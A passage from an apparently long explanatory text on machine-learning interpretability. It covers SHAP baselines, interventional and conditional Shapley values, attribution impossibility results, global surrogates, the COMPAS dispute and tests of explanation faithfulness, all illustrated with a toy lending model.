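| Average over all eight kinds of applicant | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The lender would approve each of the three people in the table, so each is reasonable to compare her with. All four rows are correct, and each adds up to the difference between 7 and the reference score. The postcode doesn't help explain why the lender refused her but approved a neighbour without debts, because both live in the same area. But it accounts for four of the five points between her and someone approved elsewhere with equally high debt. An auditor who saw only the second row, without the reference, could easily conclude that the lender's treatment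 of postcodes was not worth investigating.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines, including zero for every feature, the population average and a sample from the training data. None of these is neutral. Zero is a favourable value for debt but an unfavourable one for income, and averaging a yes/no feature, such as whether a postcode is flagged, gives a fraction that no applicant can have. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

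This choice matters directly to banks. Shanklin and colleagues describe a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The procedure ranks the reasons by Shapley values computed against reference inputs. If the applicant and the reference have the same value for a feature, it gets a Shapley value of zero and drops down the list, however much it matters in other comparisons.

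### True to the model or true to the data

When the reference is a whole population, removing a feature means replacing its value with values from other people and averaging the model's outputs. The interventional version of this method draws these values from the whole population, regardless of the applicant's remaining features. The conditional version, also called observational, draws them only from people who share those remaining features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in records about people.

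Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) put the choice in their paper's title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that returns the first of two features and ignores the second, in a population where the two are always equal. In a lending version of their example, the model gives a risk score of 1 to anyone from a flagged postcode and 0 to everyone else. The data also include ethnicity, which the model doesn't use. Half the population lives in flagged postcodes, and everyone there belongs to one ethnic minority, while nobody elsewhere does.

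The average score is 1/2. An applicant from a flagged postcode scores 1, so there is a difference of 1/2 to explain.

| What is known about the applicant | Interventional average score | Conditional average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, learning the postcode raises the score by 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and ethnicity never adds anything, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for postcode and 0 for ethnicity. In the conditional column, the feature that comes first adds 1/2 and the second adds nothing, because everyone with the applicant's ethnicity also has her postcode. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4.

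The interventional version is correct about the model. If someone edits the ethnicity field and leaves the postcode alone, the score never changes, so a claim that ethnicity contributed 1/4 to it is false. The conditional version correctly measures a different quantity, how much knowing a person's ethnicity helps predict her score. An auditor may well want this information, since it shows that the lender's high scores fall on one ethnic group even though the model has no access to ethnicity. Chen and colleagues suggest using the conditional version when a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature that was deliberately left out, but they note that a simple correlation analysis could also find such a proxy.

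But an auditor could not rely on conditional values alone. If another lender's model used ethnicity and ignored postcode, its conditional values would also be 1/4 each, so the auditor could not tell which lender used ethnicity directly. Its interventional values would be 0 for postcode and 1/2 for ethnicity, so it makes sense to compute both kinds. For the first lender, ethnicity's conditional value of 1/4 and interventional value of 0 suggest that the model ignores ethnicity but uses something associated with it. They do not prove this, because a feature the model uses can also have an interventional value of 0. In a linear model, this happens whenever the applicant's value for that feature equals the population average.

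Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then made them easier to compute by assuming that features were independent, which in effect gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional version more closely are making it worse. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, and that an experimenter can change one input without changing the others, even if the corresponding facts about people are related in the real world.

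The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on people who don't exist. Finding the effect of ethnicity requires the score of a minority applicant outside the flagged postcodes, and the data contain none. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) lists this as an important difference between the two versions. Using such made-up applicants does no harm when the model is a known formula. But a learned model had no training examples to constrain its output for them, so that output may be arbitrary and still affect the explanation of a real applicant's score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions, including the conditional version's need for an additional model of how the features are related.

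How much impossible people matter depends on the explanation's purpose. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that teenage grandmothers, for example, are no great concern if the aim is only to reconstruct the model's decision boundary. Regulators might also want to know how a deployed model behaves in hypothetical cases. But one lender's model might use only postcode and another's only ethnicity. If the two features always coincide, the models make the same decision about each real applicant and still get opposite interventional values. These values are true of the models, but they don't correspond to any difference in how the lenders treat people.

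Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on a model trained to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by one version or the other, then set up to ten of them to the population average, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This resembles a deletion test, but the interventional version was almost certain to do better because the model was linear on the scale they measured. For such a model, a feature's interventional value is exactly how much setting that feature to its average changes the score. The experiment therefore illustrates well what "true to the model" means, but it is weak as independent evidence.

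They also trained a model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, without giving it body mass index. The conditional version still credited body mass index with part of the predictions, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. This is an error for a patient who asks about the model, but it may not be for a biologist who wants to learn about the world. In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated how leukaemia samples respond to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes causing the response. Their model tended to select a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional version recovered more of the true causes by spreading credit over the rest of the group.

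They conclude that the choice depends on the application, and that the interventional version suits most cases where the aim is to explain the model itself. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which compares the two versions in a tool for checking equal treatment on US census data, still calls the choice a source of controversy. The case for the interventional version is strong when an explanation has to be true of the model.

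### What attributions cannot reveal

Even exact interventional Shapley values can fail to show whether changing one feature would change the decision. Suppose a lender adds 1 point for low income, 4 for high debt and 2 for a flagged postcode, with no joint effect, and refuses anyone who scores above 3. Relative to the reference applicant, who has none of these features, the Shapley values for an applicant with all three are again 1, 4 and 2. If she lived in an unflagged postcode, she would score 5 with this lender and be refused, but she would score 3 under the original loan model and get the loan. The attributions are correct for both models, so nobody could work out from them whether she would get the loan in an unflagged postcode.

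Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

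SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the case being explained.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around the case, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside the part of that interval the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

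Suppose an analyst uses the attributions to infer whether a little more debt would raise or lower an applicant's risk score. Let a be the analyst's worst success rate over all models in which more debt raises the score, and b the worst success rate over all models in which it lowers the score. The theorem implies that a + b is at most 1. Tossing a coin makes a and b both 1/2, so no method of inferring the direction from the attributions has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing. The same limit applies to inferring whether the score depends on debt at all.

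A model whose only feature is debt shows why. Suppose the applicant owes €30,000 and the reference applicant owes nothing. By completeness, the attribution equals the score at €30,000 minus the score at zero. If both scores are 5, the attribution is 0, whether the score is rising steeply, falling or flat at €30,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any given behaviour near the case and any given attribution, a rich class of models contains a model with both, because the model's outputs far from the case can be adjusted to produce that attribution.

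The theorem concerns what users can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. It does not imply that the attributions are wrong. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, since SHAP meets both completeness and linearity. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to any set total. It also doesn't cover models known to be linear, for which attributions do reveal how the output changes. Simple gradients, which measure how much the output changes with a tiny change in a feature, reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes.

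The guarantee is also about the worst case, so a method that can fail might still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. Loan data are tabular, so LIME's narrower claim may be an advantage there, although nobody could have known in advance which datasets it would work on.

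*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated functions, and shows that attributions to single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. For the loan applicant, an explanation could assign 1 point to low income and 6 to the combination of high debt and a flagged postcode, without having to split their joint effect.

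Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* whether an explanation rules out any way the model might behave on other cases that the prediction alone does not. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values rule out nothing more than the prediction does. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of people in tiny regions and give them any scores, without changing the SHAP values reported for the original applicant. No finite number of additional explanations solves this problem. Counterfactuals have the same weakness unless they are guaranteed to be the closest possible ones. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth has a known limit.

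This standard is demanding because it counts only what a reader can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only very probable to future research, and they think explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data. Every tree in use has finite depth, so a lender should disclose its model's complexity along with the attributions. Even then, being informative is only a minimum requirement, because an informative explanation may still not answer the applicant's question.

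*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines what can happen when a lender retrains its model. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones and so rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. According to the paper, SHAP still computes the values correctly for each model. An applicant who gets a different main reason after an update may therefore have received a correct explanation both times. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a separate criticism, using logic to argue that SHAP scores can mislead people about which features matter.

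Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, changes the output by more than 1%. If the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, and outsiders who only have a file of past decisions cannot use the approach. But many questions about a single refusal take far fewer queries. To find out whether the applicant would have got the loan in an unflagged postcode, the lender can change that one field and run the model again.

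## Explaining a whole model with a simpler one

Changing one field and running the model again helps explain one refusal. An auditor judging all of a lender's decisions would need thousands of such results and a way to summarise them. A common solution is a global surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box on all inputs, whereas LIME's formula imitates it only around one case. The weekly decision tree proposed for audits of a payment-blocking system is a global surrogate.

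### How to build a surrogate

1. Collect a set of inputs, usually the records of past applicants.
2. Query the black box and record its output for each one.
3. Train a small decision tree, a short list of rules or a linear model to predict those outputs.
4. Run both models on inputs kept out of the training, and report how often they agree.

The surrogate is trained on the lender's decisions, not on whether people later repaid their loans. A tree trained on repayments would predict repayment itself rather than describe the lender's model.

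The rate of agreement is the surrogate's fidelity:

fidelity = (1/n) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = b(xᵢ)]

Here b is the black box, g is the surrogate, and x₁ to xₙ are the n test inputs. The bracket is 1 when the two models give the same output and 0 otherwise. For models that return a score, analysts usually report the typical size of the difference between the two scores instead.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender with the three-feature loan model. Of these, 200 have high debt, and 150 of those live in flagged postcodes. An analyst who wants the simplest possible summary fits a tree with a single question and gets the rule "refuse if high debt".

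| Applicants | Number | Loan model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, any postcode | 800 | approve | approve |
| High debt, flagged postcode | 150 | refuse | refuse |
| High debt, unflagged postcode | 50 | approve | refuse |

The two models agree on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so fidelity is 95%, but a surrogate that approved everybody would score 85%. The rule also leaves out the postcode, although the lender refuses only applicants from flagged postcodes.

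All 50 errors fall in the last row. The last two rows contain people with equally high debt in different postcodes, and the model approves one group and refuses the other. Comparing them would show an auditor what the postcode does, but the surrogate refuses both groups, so its errors are concentrated where they do the most damage. Rudin warned that a reader cannot tell which of a surrogate's explanations are wrong.

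Complaints are unlikely to expose the problem either. Every applicant the lender refuses has high debt, so the stated rule fits each of them. The 50 people who contradict it got their loans, so they have no reason to ask for an explanation.

### What fidelity measures

Nauta and colleagues classify fidelity under Completeness rather than Correctness, as a measure of how much of the model's output an explanation covers. They give a global surrogate as an extreme example, since it is trained to match the model's predictions without regard to the model's internal reasoning. The training therefore produces agreement in the outputs whether or not the surrogate works the way the model does.

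If an explanation only has to be true of the model's behaviour, fidelity still looks very much like a measure of correctness. Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as covering a model's behaviour as well as its reasoning, so a surrogate may claim only to show what the model decides. Each of the surrogate's predictions is then a statement about the model, which is true if the two agree and false if they disagree. Fidelity is the share of these statements that are true.

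The reply is sound, but only for the inputs in the test. Over the eight possible kinds of applicant, counted equally, "refuse if high debt" agrees with the loan model in six cases, or 75%. The rule's 95% fidelity comes from the particular mix of people who applied. If all 200 applicants with high debt had lived in flagged postcodes, its fidelity would have been 100%, but it would still have been wrong about the next applicant with high debt from outside those postcodes. A model's behaviour includes what it would do with inputs that nobody has submitted yet. An auditor who wants to know whether the postcode matters is asking about such inputs, because the question is what happens when only the postcode changes.

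### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over a surrogate concerns COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. It is still in use, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) examines how well it works at a jail in New Mexico. Its maker, Northpointe, now called Equivant, derives the scores from a 137-item questionnaire. Race is not one of the items, as ProPublica itself reported in 2016, so the argument was about whether the score depends on race indirectly, through answers that correlate with it.

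For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records. They then fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear model of the log-odds of an outcome, to data on 6,172 defendants. The regression predicted whether a defendant received a medium or high score rather than a low one, based on race, sex, age in three bands, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again within two years.

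The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, and ProPublica reported that they were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. That percentage applies to one kind of defendant. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, the published coefficients give a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is black, which is 45% more. For a man under 25 who is otherwise the same, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, which is 27% more.

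In its main article, ProPublica said that this test had "isolated the effect of race". Rudin objects that the reporters mistook a surrogate for the real formula. Because race correlates with age and criminal history, a surrogate that models the effect of either one slightly wrong can compensate by giving weight to race.

The age bands show how this can happen. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the real formula. The company's guide for practitioners gives an equation in which the score falls by a fixed amount with each year of age. If that were right, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record, would lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. In the researchers' reconstruction, the raw score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.033 a year up to about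 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

The median black defendant in the data was 27 and the median white defendant was 33. A 27-year-old would score about 0.34 higher than a 33-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression puts both in the same age band. It could therefore attribute part of the effect of age to race, even if COMPAS contained nothing related to race. The race coefficient might be an artefact, although this does not show that all of it is.

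The critics also misdescribed ProPublica's regression. Rudin called it a linear model, and the 2018 preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker said it assumed a linear effect of age. The regression used three separate age bands, which do not assume a linear effect. The published version corrects this. The preprint also repeated the regression on slightly different data and got a race coefficient of 0.521, so the association with race is reproducible.

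Rudin and colleagues next subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Four methods did almost as well without race. The typical error of boosted decision trees, for example, was 0.521 without it and 0.506 with it. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion is less secure than the criticism of ProPublica. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.25 in their average remaining score, and nothing else in the data reveals who is in which group. A model that uses group membership and has a typical error of 0.506 would have an error of 0.521 without it, the same figures as for the boosted trees. On the reconstructed age curve, 0.25 is the difference that four and a half years of age makes for a young defendant. Comparing overall errors could easily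 make such a gap look negligible, just as 95% fidelity does with the postcode, though this does not mean that COMPAS contains one.

The researchers also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score. They expected these items to correlate strongly with race, and they accept that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses. Missing inputs are a general problem for surrogates built by outsiders. If age correlates with survey answers that the outsiders don't have, a surrogate will attribute the effect of those answers to age. Rudin and colleagues criticize ProPublica's attempt to explain COMPAS, and two others, for this reason.

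A better use of surrogates might be to look at many of them together. Rudin and colleagues mention that Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered all the models of a given type that approximate COMPAS well and looked for those that depend on race the most and the least. If that range is wide, a surrogate's good fidelity doesn't show how much COMPAS itself depends on race. In the loan example, the rules with at least 95% fidelity include one that ignores the postcode and another, "refuse if high debt and flagged postcode", that depends on it completely.

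The company's own account of the model was also unreliable. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker quote Northpointe's reply that the equation in its guide was "clearly informal" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. They take this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. If so, a practitioner who trusted the printed equation would have had a false explanation from the only party that knew the true one. Northpointe also pointed out that the violence score uses far fewer than 137 items, and Rudin and colleagues agree that it uses at most 26.

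ProPublica's finding on error rates does not depend on a surrogate model, so it would hold even if the regression were worthless. The reporters counted how often the scores were wrong for 7,214 people they could follow for two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

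These figures depend on the quality of the records, and ProPublica estimated that it had matched about 4% of people to the wrong ones.

Rudin and colleagues reject the finding too. They argue that because ProPublica adjusted for age and criminal history in its regression, it must have thought a score based only on those two would be fair, yet its error rates adjust for neither. They also show that a rule predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else has a false positive rate about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. So unequal error rates are not evidence that a model uses race. But the gap for COMPAS is about twice as large, and although they may be right that criminal history accounts for the rest, the gap would still exist. Reporters can also use controls in one analysis without conceding that the uncontrolled figures are irrelevant.

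Others drew stronger conclusions against ProPublica. Three criminologists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, wrote in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that the report relied on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that the report misspecified its regression models and misused error measures, and that its conclusion of bias is false. The company had an obvious interest in rejecting the report, and it could have settled the question about the formula by publishing it.

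ProPublica's regression was an odd surrogate for that formula because it included whether the person would be arrested again, which nobody could have known on the day of the scoring. That input makes sense for comparing the scores of black and white defendants who went on to behave alike. The regression supports the claim that, among people in the same age band with the same number of earlier offences and the same later conduct, black defendants got higher scores more often. The mistake was to present this association as the isolated effect of race.

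### Approximations as idealisations

A defender of surrogates can accept that they are partly false but deny that this is a fault, because science often relies on deliberate simplifications, which philosophers call idealisations. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the law predicts the pressure of ordinary air well, and it makes the link between pressure and temperature easier to understand than a true description of every molecule would. If being wrong somewhere disqualified an explanation, as Rudin's argument suggests, it would also disqualify much of the physics taught in schools. People may likewise learn more from a tree that correctly predicts 95% of a lender's decisions than from a million parameters that reproduce all of them.

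This is a good answer to the claim that surrogates are useless because they are inexact. But physicists know where the ideal gas law fails, for instance at very high pressure, and can avoid using it there. A fidelity score measures only how often a surrogate fails, so a user can't tell from it that "refuse if high debt" is right about everyone with low debt and wrong about a quarter of the people with high debt.

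An idealisation must also omit only what makes little difference to the question at hand, so the same surrogate can be good for one reader and bad for another. The rule "refuse if high debt" is good advice for a refused applicant, but a manager who used it to forecast refusals would expect 200 instead of 150. It also omits the one feature an auditor would want to investigate. The COMPAS regression had the opposite problem because it included the feature whose role was in dispute.

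Readers must also know that they are looking at an idealisation. Nobody thinks that molecules are points, but people who read a surrogate's rule may well take it for the model's own. Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Many of them would then be true. For example, "The lender's decisions match the applicant's debt level in 95% of cases" is correct about the 1,000 applicants and is no longer presented as the lender's rule. The summary is still incomplete, however, because it tells the auditor nothing about postcodes.

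A list of the cases on which the surrogate and the model disagree would be more useful to the auditor. In the loan example, it would contain 50 approved applicants with high debt, all from unflagged postcodes. A second small tree, fitted only to the applicants with high debt, would make its first split on postcode. But this works only if the auditor's file includes the postcode. ProPublica did not have the defendants' answers about work, education and drug use, so studying its regression's errors could not have shown whether those answers accounted for the difference between black and white defendants.

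## How correctness is tested

Anyone with access to a model can test a surrogate by counting how often the two make the same prediction. An attribution or a rationale makes no predictions by itself, and nobody has a list of the true reasons for a neural network's outputs to compare it with. Researchers therefore test these explanations indirectly, either by trying the explanation method on a model they already understand or by changing the model or its input and checking whether the explanation fits the result.

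### Models with known reasoning

In a white-box check, the tester takes a model that people can read, runs the explanation method on it as if it were a black box, and compares the explanation with how the model actually computes its output. For example, a method that gave employment history any weight in the loan model would fail, because the model's formula doesn't include it.

Even a tester who knows the formula must decide whether the right attributions are 1, 4 and 2 or 1, 6 and 4. A pass also applies only to the model tested. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that a linear model's gradient equals its weights. A gradient-based method would therefore pass a white-box check on a linear model, but that would be little evidence of how well it explains a deep network.

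In the synthetic data check, the tester creates a dataset with a simple rule, trains a black box on it, and treats the rule as the correct explanation. Nauta and colleagues describe artificial pictures of flowers in which only colour separates the classes, so a correct explanation should highlight the coloured area. The test assumes that the model has learned the intended rule. Nauta and colleagues advise checking at least that the model predicts well, but it could do so using a different feature. If every red flower also had a longer stem, the model might have learned to use stem length instead of colour.

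Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried this approach with images generated by fixed rules. The approach limited them to very simple models, and the results could not be used to predict what happened with more complex ones.

### Randomising the model's parameters

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation in advance. The test replaces a network's parameters, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. This makes the network's outputs meaningless, so an explanation that accurately describes the network should change too.

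They applied the test to saliency maps, which are image attributions that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. Their largest model was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In one version of the test, they randomised the network in stages from output to input, and in another, they randomised one layer at a time. After each step, they compared the new map with the original using rank correlations and two measures of visual similarity.

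Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to find important regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps did not change however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed. Someone using these maps to debug a model would have seen the same picture even if the model had learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model or training data, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

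Integrated Gradients had mixed results. In one example, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The method in effect multiplies gradients by the image, so the bird's outline stays visible even when the gradients are random, and people judging the map by eye would have missed the change.

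A second test shuffles the labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the networks' explanation maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses gave the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations could not reflect the link between scan and diagnosis.

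Passing the randomisation test is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as Nauta and colleagues stress. A faulty program might calculate the loan applicant's Shapley values correctly but swap the labels for income and postcode. It would report 2 for low income, 4 for high debt and 1 for the postcode. A notice with room for two reasons would then list debt and income and leave out the postcode, even though the postcode contributed more than income. If, after randomisation, low income adds 4, high debt adds 1, and debt and postcode together add 2, the program would report 1 for income, 2 for debt and 4 for the postcode. Its output has changed, so it passes the test, although both explanations are false.

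A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, but it also depends on the task and data, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows. Its modified test uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The usual photographs often contain just one prominent object, which a random network's map may also highlight.

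### Deleting features one at a time or in sequence

Most tests change the input and leave the model as it is. In single deletion, the tester removes one feature, records how far the model's score falls, and puts the feature back before removing the next. According to Nauta and colleagues, correct attributions should be proportional to these changes, and a feature that makes no difference should get zero. One common measure is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in score. For the refused applicant, the score falls by 1 without low income, 6 without high debt and 4 without the flagged postcode. The Shapley values of 1, 4 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95 with these falls. A very narrow LIME fit, with coefficients close to 1, 6 and 4, would have a correlation of almost exactly 1.

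Deleting one feature at a time misses features that can substitute for each other, such as two problems for which the model applies a single penalty if either is present. When both are present, removing just one doesn't change the output, so an explanation that gave both features zero importance would pass the test.

Incremental deletion removes features cumulatively, usually starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve:

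AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [s(x) − s(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L

Here s(x) is the original score, xₖ is the input after k removals, and L is the total number of removals. A tester can also remove the lowest-ranked features first. The score should then fall slowly, so a lower AOPC is better.

The loan model shows that the two directions can favour different rankings.

| Ranking | Scores, top feature removed first | AOPC (higher is better) | Scores, bottom feature removed first | AOPC (lower is better) |
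|---|---|---|---|---|
| debt, postcode, income | 7, 1, 1, 0 | 4.75 | 7, 6, 2, 0 | 3.25 |
| debt, income, postcode | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 7, 3, 2, 0 | 4 |

Removing features from the top down favours the ranking with income above postcode, although income never changes this lender's decisions. Once debt has been removed, postcode has no effect, so removing it second changes nothing. Removing features from the bottom up favours the other ranking. A lender that wanted to avoid discussing postcodes could choose the top-down version and truthfully report its result.

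Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the curve with one for a random order. The average AOPC over all six possible orders of the three features is 4.17 when the top feature goes first. The best possible result is 5, so on a model this small the test barely distinguishes a good ranking from a random one.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Since a rationale has no numbers to correlate with anything, it needs a different measure. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets, introduced two. If R is the set of features that the rationale names, then:

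comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

In the benchmark, the features are words and s is the probability of the class the model predicted. If the prediction depends on the named words, deleting them should lower the score a lot, so a higher comprehensiveness is better. If the named words are enough for the prediction, keeping only those words should barely lower the score, so a lower sufficiency is better. (The sufficiency of Dasgupta and colleagues is a different quantity, a probability over other cases.)

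The applicant's score is 7, which gives these results for four possible rationales:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged postcode | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 − 0 = 7 |
| Low income | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| High debt and low income | 7 − 0 = 7 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| High debt and flagged postcode | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 6 = 1 |

The explanation "flagged postcode" scores higher than "low income" on comprehensiveness but lower on sufficiency, because comprehensiveness tests whether the model's output depends on the cited feature, while sufficiency tests whether that feature is enough to produce the output.

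Comprehensiveness also gives its highest mark to "high debt and low income", ahead of the two features that decide every refusal. Removing the debt also disables the postcode, so this rationale gets credit for four points that are partly due to a feature it omits. Sufficiency reveals the omission, because debt and income alone leave a score of only 3. Running both tests therefore makes sense, although *ERASER* presents them as a starting point and describes measuring faithfulness as "ripe for additional research".

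### Explanation infidelity

A tester can also ask how well attributions predict the effect of larger changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a measure for this:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input x. The product I · φ is the fall in the score predicted from the attributions, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. E averages the squared difference between the two over the changes the tester chose. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

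For yes/no features, the predicted fall is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. If the tester removes one feature at a time from the loan applicant, the Shapley values 1, 4 and 2 miss the true falls by 0, 2 and 2, so their infidelity is 8/3. The values 1, 6 and 4 have an infidelity of zero. But if the tester removes all three features at once, the Shapley values add up to the true fall of 7, while the other values add up to 11 and have an infidelity of 16.

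Yeh and colleagues prove that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. For tiny changes to single features, the best explanation approaches the gradient. When features are removed one at a time, it lists how much each removal changes the model's output. When sets of features are removed, with a certain weighting of the sets, it is the Shapley values. Low infidelity thus shows that the attributions predict the effects of the kind of change the tester chose, and developers can usually find a kind that suits their own method.

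The same paper measures sensitivity, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Users may well want low sensitivity, but it is not evidence of correctness, because a program that gave every applicant the same explanation would have a sensitivity of zero.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Every deletion test has to replace what it deletes with something else. Setting a feature of the loan model to "no" is harmless, because the formula is defined for all eight kinds of applicant. But a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out, or an applicant with a large mortgage and an income of zero, may be unlike anything in a model's training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The output for them is still genuine behaviour of the model, but the score may fall because the input is strange rather than because the feature is missing.

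In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy an image classifier can lose because altered pictures are unlike those it was trained on. Their ResNet-50 network labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and the new networks got 63.53% right. The remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the necessary information, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

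Their remedy is a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they removed the pixels it ranked highest from every training and test image, varying the share removed from 10% to 90%. For each share, they trained five new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. A good method should find the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most. Across three image datasets, gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels at every share, and no better than an edge filter. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

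### Why retraining tests a different model

Hooker and colleagues accept that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the explanations. They argue that the test is still meaningful because, if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. The argument is weaker when accuracy does not fall, since another feature may carry the same information.

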